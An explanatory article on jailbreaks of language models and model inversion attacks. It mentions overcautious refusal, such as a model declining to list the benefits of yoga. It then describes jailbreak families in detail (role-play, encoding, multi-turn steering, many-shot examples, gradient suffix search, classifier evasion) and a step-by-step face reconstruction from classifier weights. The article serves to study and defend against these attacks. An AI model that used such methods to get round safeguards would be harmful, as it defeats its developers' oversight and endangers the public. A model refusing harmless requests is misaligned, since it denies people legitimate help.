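# Jailbreaks and model inversion: attacks on what a model has learned, and why vulnerability scanners do not find them

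## What a deployed model is and what a software vulnerability is

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that makes a deployed AI model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. Model inversion reconstructs a model's training data, or sensitive facts about the people in that data, from the trained model. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that exploit what a system has learned from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes such attacks from traditional cyberattacks, such as those on the platform a model runs on, which it leaves to older taxonomies.

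Many organisations check their systems with a vulnerability scanner, a tool that compares code, components and running services with known flaws or fixed rules. A system can pass such a scan with no findings and still write prohibited text, or reveal a recognisable face from its training photographs, when someone sends it the right inputs, because neither attack requires a coding mistake.

### The layers of a deployed model

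Suppose a bank runs two AI models. A language model, which generates text, answers customers in a chatbot on the bank's website. A face-recognition classifier, which sorts images into known categories, decides whether the person at a staff entrance is an employee and, if so, which one. The bank downloaded the language model, which its developer had published, and trained it further on transcripts of old customer conversations. It trained the classifier on photographs of its staff. One Python web application serves both models.

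A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model's outputs fit its training data. A large language model has billions of them, stored in a file. The file does nothing until a framework loads it. The framework is general-purpose software that combines an input with the weights in a long fixed sequence of multiplications and additions and returns the result. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* likewise describes models as mathematical systems in binary files, with the interfaces and business logic in the software around them. Programmers wrote the framework and the surrounding software, but the weights came from training.

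The application is built around the framework. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), a paper for the security company NCC Group, describes a typical layout, which the bank's application follows. A front-end API (a set of requests that one program accepts from others) receives customers' messages and passes them to the language model. A back-end API fetches protected records from a data server. The language model can also call the back-end API, which is how the chatbot looks up a balance. The bank's front-end API also receives pictures from the door camera and passes them to the classifier.

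The safeguards that should stop prohibited output are spread across the system. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests by changing its weights. A safety classifier is a separate model, with its own weights, that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as dangerous. Access limits and monitoring are ordinary code in the application. A colleague could therefore review the code that provides part of the bank's protection, but the rest is stored as numerical weights.

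### Written rules and model logic

One rule in the application stops customers from opening each other's accounts:

```
if account.owner != request.user:
    raise PermissionDenied
```

Anyone who knows a little Python can read these two lines and work out what they will do for any customer and any account. If the programmer made a mistake, or forgot the check on one page of the site, the mistake is at a specific line in a specific file.

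The chatbot also declines to write messages that impersonate the bank's fraud department, but no line anywhere contains that rule. A model is a function $y = f_\theta(x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ the output and $\theta$ the weights. For a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. This loop produces refusals in the same way as any other answer. During refusal training, the developer adjusted $\theta$ until refusals became the likely continuation of prohibited requests. The weights then hold a tendency to refuse that carries over to similar requests, but nothing in them specifies which requests count as similar. If a request is phrased in a way that the training examples did not cover, the practical way to learn how the model will respond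 is to send it the request.

Model logic is the rule from input to output that a model has learned and holds in its weights. For the face classifier, the input $x$ is an image and the output $y$ is a list of scores, one for each employee, that add up to one. Entry to the building depends on both this learned rule and a rule written in code. A line of Python opens the door if the highest score exceeds 0.95, and the weights determine which images get such a score.

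A reviewer could check that line of Python and the framework's arithmetic and find nothing wrong with either. The multiplications are still correct during a jailbreak. In NVIDIA's account of such attacks, the model "applies its parameters as trained".

### What each attack violates

In the NIST glossary, Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as an attack in which the system's primary user tries to get round restrictions on the model's output through ordinary queries. A customer might get the bank's chatbot to draft a convincing text message that appears to come from the fraud department, to send to strangers. That violates a usage policy, which is the bank's or the model developer's decision about what people may use the model for. The customer can do this without entering anyone's account, reading a protected record or altering a file.

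Model inversion violates the confidentiality of training data. An attacker who repeatedly alters an image and keeps the changes that raise the face classifier's score for one employee may end up with a picture that resembles her. The attacker needs no access to the staff photographs, which the bank may even have deleted after training. Vassilev and colleagues note that cryptographic methods can protect the data throughout training and still leave the finished model open to this kind of attack. Their glossary has no entry for model inversion. Instead, it has entries for data reconstruction, which recovers sensitive training data from aggregate information, and attribute inference, which fills in a sensitive detail of a record that the attacker already knows in part. For generative models, the glossary has training-data extraction, in which prompts lead a model to output its training data.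 The bank's chatbot, for example, might repeat passages it memorised from a customer's old conversation.

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by direction, which helps distinguish jailbreaks from model inversion. In a jailbreak, data act on the model, as the attacker supplies an input to change its behaviour. In model inversion, information flows from the model back towards the data.

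Four other attacks turn up in the same discussions:

- Prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an uploaded letter, so the attacker can be a third party and the user the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.
- Membership inference settles only whether a given record was in the training data, and reconstructs nothing.
- Theft of weights takes the model and not the data behind it, either through a break-in that copies the file or through queries from which an outsider estimates the parameters.
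- Data poisoning comes earlier, when an attacker plants or alters training examples, while jailbreaks and inversion work on models whose training nobody has tampered with.

Definitions of these attacks vary, most of all for prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues apply that term to any attack that exploits the way untrusted input is combined with a trusted party's prompt, which includes some jailbreaks. One attack can also make another easier. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made membership inference easier, and point out that an attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can use that copy for inversion.

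### Black-box and white-box access

A copy helps an attacker because it includes the model's weights. With black-box access, an attacker can only send queries and look at the answers, so they have to find better inputs by trial and error. With white-box access, the attacker also has the weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure, for each number in the input, how much the output would change if that number went up slightly. The attacker can then calculate which way to change the input.

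Black-box access gives some attackers more information than others, because services differ in what they return. A stranger at the bank's staff entrance learns only whether the door opens, while a program that calls the classifier through the API might receive the score for every employee. The customer in the chat window has black-box access to the chatbot, but anyone can download the underlying language model. An attacker can therefore develop a jailbreak with white-box access to the published version and then try it on the bank's chatbot. White-box access to the classifier would require something like a contractor copying the weights file from the server.

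The NIST definition is stricter than the common one. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data. They call an attacker with partial knowledge, such as the parameters but not the data, "gray-box". The NIST definition doesn't suit model inversion very well, since an attacker who already had the training data would have nothing to reconstruct. Researchers on inversion usually use "white-box" to mean access to the weights and gradients. Under either definition, the reason to study a white-box attacker is to test a system and its defences against the worst case.

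### How an ordinary flaw looks

Software security has a settled way of describing defects in code. SQL injection is a good specimen, SQL being the language in which programs query databases. MITRE's *CWE-89* gives an example in which a program should show each user only that user's own items. It builds its query by pasting whatever the user typed between two quotation marks. If a user named wiley types `name' OR 'a'='a`, the database receives this:

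```
SELECT * FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'name' OR 'a'='a';
```

The quotation mark after `name` ends the value early, and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since "a" always equals "a", the database returns everybody's items. One remedy MITRE lists is the parameterised query, which passes the command and the user's text separately so that the database never interprets the text as SQL.

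Three public systems record such flaws. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) catalogues types of weakness, in which SQL injection is number 89. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) lists individual vulnerabilities in particular products. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates their severity from 0 to 10. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) defines a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or a set of conditions that allows the violation of a security policy. Each CVE record must name at least one affected or possibly affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, and should name the versions that fix it. People disagree about whether a jailbreak can meet the definition of a vulnerability.

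A real case shows the three together. Suppose the bank's developers built their application on Django, a widely used Python web framework. On 5 November 2025, Django (2025) disclosed CVE-2025-64459, a possible SQL injection in its own functions `QuerySet.filter()`, `exclude()` and `get()`, and in its class `Q`. The announcement linked to the patches and to three repaired versions, 5.2.8, 5.1.14 and 4.2.26. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), the entry in a Spanish public database, gives the type as CWE-89 and the score as 9.1, which counts as critical. OSV's *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), from a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists the ratings behind the score. An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network with little difficulty, without an account or any action by a victim, and the impact on confidentiality and integrity is high.

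The score describes the flaw and gives little information about the risk to any one user of Django. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the explanation of CVSS from the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". To exploit the Django flaw, for example, an attacker must get a specially built set of arguments to one of those functions. If the bank's code never passes user-supplied arguments there, the bank has little exposure to the flaw, even though its software contains it.

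Either way, a bank running version 5.2.7 knows to install 5.2.8, and anyone can confirm the repair by checking the version number.

SQL injection somewhat resembles attacks on language models. nccdavid traces prompt injection to the lack of any separation between data and code in current models. A parameterised query enforces that separation for a database. The similarity is limited for jailbreaks, because a customer's message is supposed to steer the chatbot. Even if a model kept instructions and data perfectly apart, its model logic would still have to determine which of the customer's own requests to refuse. The Django upgrade doesn't change that logic, because both weights files stay the same, byte for byte. A message that jailbroke the chatbot under 5.2.7 should therefore work just as well under 5.2.8, and the classifier will return the same scores for the same faces.

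## How jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards

### The path of a prohibited request

Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from the fraud department. In a system with a full set of safeguards, the request goes through an input classifier, then the language model, then an output classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which the AI developer Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

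The input classifier reads the whole message before the model answers and scores how likely it is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the software blocks the message. Otherwise the model writes a refusal or an answer, one token at a time. The output classifier reads the answer as it appears. After every token it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the software cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a threshold of its own. A jailbreak of the whole system therefore has to meet all of these conditions with the same message:

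$$s_{\text{in}}(x) < \tau_{\text{in}}, \qquad y \text{ complies with the request}, \qquad s_{\text{out}}(y_{1:t}) < \tau_{\text{out}} \text{ for every } t$$

Here $x$ is the message, $y$ is the answer, $y_{1:t}$ is its first $t$ tokens, $s$ is a classifier's score, and $\tau$ is the threshold.

Every stage can let a harmful message through or block a harmless one. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones, such as a customer's question about how to recognise a fake message from the fraud department. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues first tested refused far more often than their later versions, one of which raised the refusal rate on Anthropic's real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

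The classifiers also miss harmful content when they process only part of an exchange. An input classifier has to estimate from the message alone what kind of answer the model will give. An output classifier that reads only the answer cannot detect that "flour" stands for something else if the customer set up that code in the message. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained their input classifier to block attempts to set up such codes.

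All of these errors come from learned weights, but the code that connects the stages can fail too. When Sharma and colleagues paid outside testers to attack their system, one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak. The cause was an implementation error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. A programmer can fix that error in the code, but when the model itself answers a request it should have refused, researchers have had to look for the cause in how developers train models to refuse.

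### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Much of the later work starts from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, who proposed that refusal training fails in two ways.

Some jailbreaks exploit what Wei and colleagues called competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a message that makes refusal conflict with the other two goals. In an attack they named prefix injection, the message tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful, compliant phrase. That instruction is harmless, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. After such a phrase, a refusal would be very unlikely in the kind of text the model learned from.

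Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 requests that the developers' own testers had classed as harmful. The attack got on-topic answers to about seven requests, but only about two when they replaced the compliant phrase with "Hello!". Another attack forbade the model to use words and phrases common in refusals, and got answers to eight. When they inverted the rules, so that the message invited the model to apologise, it got none. The numbers are small, but the controls make it hard to attribute the effect only to the length or oddness of the messages.

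The other failure is mismatched generalisation. A model first learns from an enormous and varied body of text, then goes through refusal training on a much narrower set of examples, so it can have abilities that the refusal training never covered. GPT-4, for example, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing any data as letters and digits. When both the request and the answer were in Base64, it answered 34% of the 32 requests. The same attack got almost nothing from the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly failed to make sense of the encoded text. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, partly because the more capable model was more exposed to this attack.

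The strongest attack tested combined several techniques and worked on 94% of the requests to GPT-4. Anthropic appears to have trained Claude v1.3 specifically against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack got an answer.

Those models are long out of date, but researchers still use the explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines mismatched generalisation using compound attacks, and reports that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed together, because the combination is less like anything in its refusal training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) is more cautious, calling the two failures a prominent hypothesis and describing the specific reasons why safeguards fail as still insufficiently understood.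 That caution seems fair, because Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights of the models they tested and acknowledged that they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. Their account predicts fairly well which kinds of message will work, but it doesn't describe what happens inside a model when one does.

### Refusal in the first few words

Prefix injection works by controlling how an answer begins, and Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found out why the beginning matters so much. They compared open models before and after refusal training. They gave both versions a harmful request $x$ together with the first part of a harmful answer, $y_{<k}$, and measured how far apart the two versions' predictions for the next token were:

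$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ. It was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Refusal training had changed how the model was likely to start an answer, but had barely changed most of its predictions for the rest of a harmful answer.

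Two further experiments support this reading. Qi and colleagues took a version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, without refusal training and forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of 330 harmful instructions that led to harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. They also supplied models that had refusal training with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50%. This second technique, called prefilling, requires an interface that lets the attacker write the start of the model's answer. Owners of open models always have that control, and some commercial interfaces have offered it too.

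Training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers don't write ones that start to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores answers that the model produces. A model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it almost never gets a penalty for continuing one.

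Later work suggests that this shallowness comes from the usual training methods and is not built into language models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard preference training with a version that presents the material in stages. Across three models, the staged version suppressed harmful continuations about three times as strongly in total. The gain held between the 20th and 100th tokens of the answer, and the models resisted prefilling better.

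*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal state contains enough information to identify a harmful answer as harmful, even long after the model has begun writing it. This signal is weak in the answer's tokens. It becomes clear when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and read the model's internal numbers at that point, and it gets clearer the further the harmful answer has gone.

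### The refusal direction

Those internal numbers are called activations. As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, which one can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for refusal in that space. They averaged a model's activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

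$$\mathbf{r} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmful}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They computed this difference at several layers and token positions, and kept the one that controlled refusal best. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ as the same arrow scaled to length one, they could remove that component from every activation $\mathbf{x}$ while the model ran:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$$

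Removing the component along $\mathbf{r}$ largely stopped 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, from refusing harmful requests. Adding $\mathbf{r}$ made models refuse harmless requests. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous.

Someone using a chat window can't edit a model's activations, but Arditi and colleagues found that text alone can have a similar effect. They appended a string of tokens, found by a computer search, to 128 harmful requests to a small model, Qwen 1.8B. The activations then pointed along the refusal direction about as little as they do for harmless requests, while random strings of the same length made little difference. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction normally draw on the tokens of the request, but with the string attached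 they drew on the string instead. This gives some view of what happens inside a model during a jailbreak, though Arditi and colleagues point out that it comes from one string and one small model.

They also left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like harm or danger. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) addressed that question in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, using three open models. They found one direction for harmfulness, readable at the last token of the user's request, and another for refusal, readable after the fixed markers that the software adds to the end of the request. To separate the two, they asked a model whether a harmless request could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction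 generally left it at "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, that push should also have changed the answer to "Certainly".

Zhao and colleagues then examined successful jailbreaks. Optimised strings and role-play templates generally suppressed the refusal signal. In some of these cases the harmfulness signal stayed high, so the model still represented the request as harmful but did not refuse it. Persuasive rewording sometimes lowered the harmfulness signal itself, so the model represented the request as less harmful.

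Other researchers have revised the claim that there is only one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports cones of directions in which every direction controls refusal, with up to five dimensions in all the models it covers. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts refusals into 11 kinds and finds a different direction for each, but pushing along any of them has much the same effect. The model refuses more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, still describes the single direction as the basis for later jailbreak and defence methods. The original claim was too simple, but a small part of the activation space seems to account for much of refusal, at least in open models of moderate size. Nobody has shown the same for the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders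 can't inspect.

### The families of attack

People usually group jailbreaks by what the attacker does. To make tests repeatable, MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has argued for grouping them by how they act on the model, with exactly one category for each attack. In practice, attackers mix techniques, so a single attack may combine several of the families below.

**Role-play and false context.** The attacker asks the model to answer as a character who has no restrictions, or claims a respectable purpose such as research. An early example is DAN ("Do Anything Now"), an attack on ChatGPT that Kumari cites in *Explained*, an article for the newspaper *Business Standard*. Role-play relies on competing objectives, because the model's training to follow instructions favours staying in character. Wei and colleagues note that DAN also asks for answers that open with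 the character's name, which steers the first few tokens away from a refusal.

A false context can work differently, because a claimed purpose may change whether a request is harmful. Someone who trains bank staff to spot fraud has a good reason to want a sample scam message, but the chatbot cannot check who is asking. Safety classifiers have the same difficulty. When Zhao and colleagues collected prompts that had jailbroken the open model Qwen2, the classifier Llama Guard 3 detected 97.8% of those with optimised strings but only 17.8% of those that used persuasion.

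**Disguised or encoded wording.** These jailbreaks rely on mismatched generalisation. Attackers use ciphers, misspellings, rare languages or innocent synonyms that the model can still interpret but its refusal training didn't cover. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by putting requests into verse. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that nearly any change of style would work.

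*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, found that the models refuse less when they have to answer a dangerous multiple-choice question with a single letter. This fits both failures that Wei and colleagues described, because the required format leaves no room for the usual words of a refusal, and refusal training probably contained few questions of that sort.

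**Gradual steering over several turns.** The attacker starts with ordinary questions and moves towards the prohibited one in small steps. Kumari describes one such technique, Crescendo, which Microsoft published in 2024 and said could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. A language model's input is the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier answers. If those answers are already close to the prohibited material, the next step is a small, natural continuation. This probably works in much the same way as a prefilled opening.

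Researchers at Cisco, a networking and security company, tested several leading models with long conversations. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* reports that none of the models was completely resistant. The testers escalated their requests gradually, adopted personas, reworded requests after a refusal and spread tasks over several turns. They complained that most safety tests use single prompts, so a model can do well on them and still fail in a conversation.

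**Long runs of fabricated examples.** The attacker fills the input with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then puts the real request at the end. Language models continue patterns in their input, so a user can teach one a new format with a few examples. In this attack, the same ability competes with refusal. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tried an early version with only a few examples, which worked on 53% of their 32 requests to GPT-4 and none of those to Claude v1.3. Models now accept far longer inputs, which can hold many more examples. However, the technique does little to hide the answer, and Sharma and colleagues list it among the attacks that their output classifier mitigates.

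**Splitting a task into harmless-looking parts.** An attacker can break up a prohibited request within one message and have the model reassemble it, or ask separate questions and combine the answers themselves. The bank's customer might ask for a polite security notice, then for a more urgent version, and add a fraudulent phone number without the model's help. Neither request is prohibited, and a bank might send such a notice itself. The harm comes from the combination and what the customer means to do with it, so a safeguard that judges one message at a time has nothing to detect. Better refusal training wouldn't help much unless the model also began to refuse the harmless parts.

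### Automated search

The other families of jailbreak depend on a person thinking of a suitable wording, but a computer can search for one. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports a proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt exists that defeats them. The proof does not show how to find that prompt or how much effort it would take, so whether an attacker can find it in practice depends on how well the search works.

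With white-box access, an attacker can use gradients. They choose a short compliant opening $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$ and look for extra tokens $s$ to append to the request $x$, so that the model becomes as likely as possible to begin its answer with that opening:

$$\max_{s} \; \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_\theta(c_i \mid x, s, c_{<i})$$

The objective does not cover the rest of the answer. Qi and colleagues point out that it still works as a substitute for the attacker's real aim because refusal is concentrated in the first few tokens. The result is usually a string that makes no sense to a human reader, like the one Arditi and colleagues studied.

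There are too many possible strings to try blindly, so the search uses the model's weights to compute gradients, which indicate which token replacements are likely to raise the probability. An attacker who faces a closed model can run the search on an open one and hope that the resulting string also works on the closed one. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues described the evidence on such transfer as unclear.

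Attackers can also search for jailbreaks without access to a model's weights. Wei and colleagues had GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words in a request so that a program could disguise them. In a larger effort, described in the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the AI security nonprofit FAR.AI collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It ran 1,000 random combinations of them against each of four leading models, then 500 guided by experts. The random combinations alone produced universal jailbreaks for two of the four models. Wei and colleagues saw the same weakness in 2023. The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of techniques, and developers can't train against them all.

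### Attacks on the classifiers

An attack on the model has to change how it responds to a request, while an attack on a classifier aims to disguise the content so that the classifier doesn't recognise it but the model can still work with it. Wei and colleagues argued in 2023 that a safeguard has to be about as sophisticated as the model it protects, since a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it. But developers want classifiers to be small and use little compute, because they run on every message.

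*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. In reconstruction attacks, a tester scattered the pieces of a request through harmless material, such as a long piece of program code, and told the model to reassemble them. No single passage looked harmful to the input classifier. In output obfuscation attacks, the tester had the model disguise its answer, for instance by using harmless names in place of sensitive ones. An output classifier that read only the answer lacked the context needed to decode it. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt.

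Disguises like these make the model less accurate, because it has to decode the request and encode the answer while it works on the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model got 74.2% right normally, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Wrong answers are a serious drawback for an attacker who lacks the expertise to notice them. But one attack reduced accuracy much less than the other, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that attackers can probably find others that reduce it even less.

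Attackers also learn less from a classifier than from a model. A model's half-hearted refusal may hint that the attacker is getting close, whereas a classifier only blocks a message or lets it through. This made automated search against classifiers look impractical until the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking. AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Anthropic's classifiers when the attacker sees only whether an input is blocked. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that the method combines many of these yes-or-no results into a score that the search can improve step by step. CNAS adds that such searches find something because a classifier learns the line between permitted and prohibited text from examples, and no set of examples fixes that line perfectly, so some harmful text will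 always fall on the permitted side.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable technique that works on most prohibited requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a person without training who wanted to make a weapon would need detailed answers to many different questions. The answers would also have to be reliable, since that person couldn't check them. A jailbreak that works on one question in twenty would be of little use to them, although it could be enough for somebody who wants a single scam message.

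Researchers differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require success on "the vast majority" of queries in a domain, Cunningham and colleagues refer to a majority, and FAR.AI counts anything above three quarters. CNAS uses the term for a text that works across many requests, even in unrelated domains. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses a scale of scope instead of a single cut-off for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the scale runs from zero, for a jailbreak that works for one specific action or target, to three, for one that works across at least two unrelated categories of attack.

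Whether a jailbreak counts as universal also depends on how detailed the answers must be. Sharma and colleagues gave their testers ten questions, and no tester got all ten answered with even half the detail of an unprotected model. When the answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no tester got past six. A technique that got six answers would count as universal if the threshold were a majority, but not if it were three quarters. The word "universal" therefore means little unless the threshold is stated. This was one difficulty with Anthropic's description, in June 2026, of a reported jailbreak of its model Claude Fable 5 as narrow and non-universal.

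Research on activations may explain why some techniques work across different requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the refusal direction is similar across categories of risk, while the harmfulness direction varies more. An attack that suppresses refusal should therefore work on many requests, whereas one that makes a request seem harmless needs a story that fits it. Nobody seems to have tested this directly. Optimised strings, at least, work less often when they are designed for reuse. In a comparison that Arditi and colleagues report for Llama-2 7B, strings tailored to each request worked on 34.5% of the test requests, and strings meant for all of them worked on 20%.

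A jailbreak that works well on one model can fail on another. In Wei and colleagues' study, the most effective ready-made prompt was a role-play text from a website for sharing jailbreaks. It worked on 75% of the 32 requests to GPT-4 but never worked on Claude v1.3.

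## How model inversion reconstructs training data from a classifier

An attacker who inverts a model starts from an output, such as a name or a drug dose, and works back to the input that probably went with it.

### Inferring a missing attribute

*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) described the first attack called model inversion. Its target was a model that suggests doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of variants in two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9. The model is a linear regression, which adds up a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and genetic variants, each multiplied by a learned coefficient. Medical researchers often publish such models but keep the patients' records private.

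The attacker in this study wants to know a patient's genotype. They already know some of the patient's other attributes and the dose on which the patient eventually settled. They also know how common each genotype is in the data and how large the model's errors usually are, since studies commonly publish both. For each possible genotype, the attacker completes the patient's record, runs the model and compares the suggested dose with the real one. A genotype ranks high if it is common and if the suggested dose comes close:

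$$P(t \mid v, y) \;\propto\; P(t)\, \cdot \, P\big(y \mid f(v,t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is a candidate genotype, $v$ is everything else the attacker knows about the patient, $y$ is the real dose and $f(v,t)$ is the dose the model suggests. $P(t)$ is the prior, the genotype's frequency before considering the dose. The other factor is the likelihood of the real dose, given the model's suggestion. If other attributes are missing too, the attacker sums the result over all their possible values.

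VKORC1 has three possible genotypes. With invented numbers for one patient, the calculation looks like this:

| Genotype | Prior | Likelihood of the dose | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| A/G | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| A/A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The products add up to 0.26, and dividing each one by that sum gives the posterior, the probability of each genotype given the dose. Using the model changes the attacker's best guess from G/G to A/A, which would still be wrong slightly more than half the time.

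The attack guessed real patients' VKORC1 genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for always guessing the most common genotype. A model that Fredrikson and colleagues trained specifically to predict the genotype was only about five percentage points more accurate than the attack. For CYP2C9, neither the attack nor the specially trained model did better than always guessing the most common genotype, which was right for 75% of patients. A linear model apparently can't capture much of the link between that gene and the other attributes. An attacker can recover an attribute only to the extent that the model's output depends on it.

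Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, applied the same idea to decision trees, which reach a prediction through a series of questions. One tree was trained on responses to a survey about how Americans like their steak. The survey also asked whether people had ever cheated on their partners, and 332 respondents answered both questions. The attack used only the tree's predictions, and 85.7% of the people it identified as having answered "yes" to the question about cheating had done so.

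The website that hosted the tree also let users download it, along with the number of respondents who had followed each path. Using those counts, the attack was right every time it predicted "yes", but it found only 21.1% of the people who had said "yes". On a survey of 16,127 people that asked about watching pornography, the counts raised the share of "yes" predictions that were correct from 38.8% to 100%, but the attack found fewer than 1% of the people who had said "yes". Over everyone in that survey, it was slightly less accurate than always guessing "no". Average accuracy can therefore make an attack look harmless when it exposes a few people with near certainty.

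### Reconstructing a face

An attacker can try three genotypes one after another, but cannot try every possible photograph. The pictures that Fredrikson and colleagues used in 2015 had about 10,300 pixels, each with any brightness from black to white. The attacker has to search for a likely image:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_{x} \; \Big[ \log p_\theta(y \mid x) + \lambda \log p(x) \Big]$$

In this formula, $y$ is now the label, such as an employee's name, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the classifier's score for that label on image $x$. The other term is a prior on images, which is higher for realistic faces than for random patterns, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. When $\lambda$ is 1, this is the warfarin calculation in logarithms, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

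The 2015 attack used a simpler version. It minimised a cost, one minus the classifier's score for the target, and had no prior on faces at all. Suppose a contractor has copied the weights of the bank's face classifier and wants a picture of one employee. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The contractor chooses her label and starts with a blank image.
2. They run the image through the classifier and read her score, which will be low.
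3. They use the weights to compute the gradient of her score for every pixel.
4. They brighten the pixels that would raise the score and darken those that would lower it, by a small amount each. They may also remove noise and sharpen the result.
5. They go back to step 2 with the new image, and stop when the score no longer improves or they reach a set number of rounds. They keep the image with the best score.

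Each round is an update of the form

$$x_{i} = \text{Process}\big(x_{i-1} - \eta \, \nabla c(x_{i-1})\big)$$

where $c$ is the cost, $\eta$ is the size of the step and "Process" is the optional clean-up. Fredrikson and colleagues used a step of 0.1 and at most 5,000 rounds.

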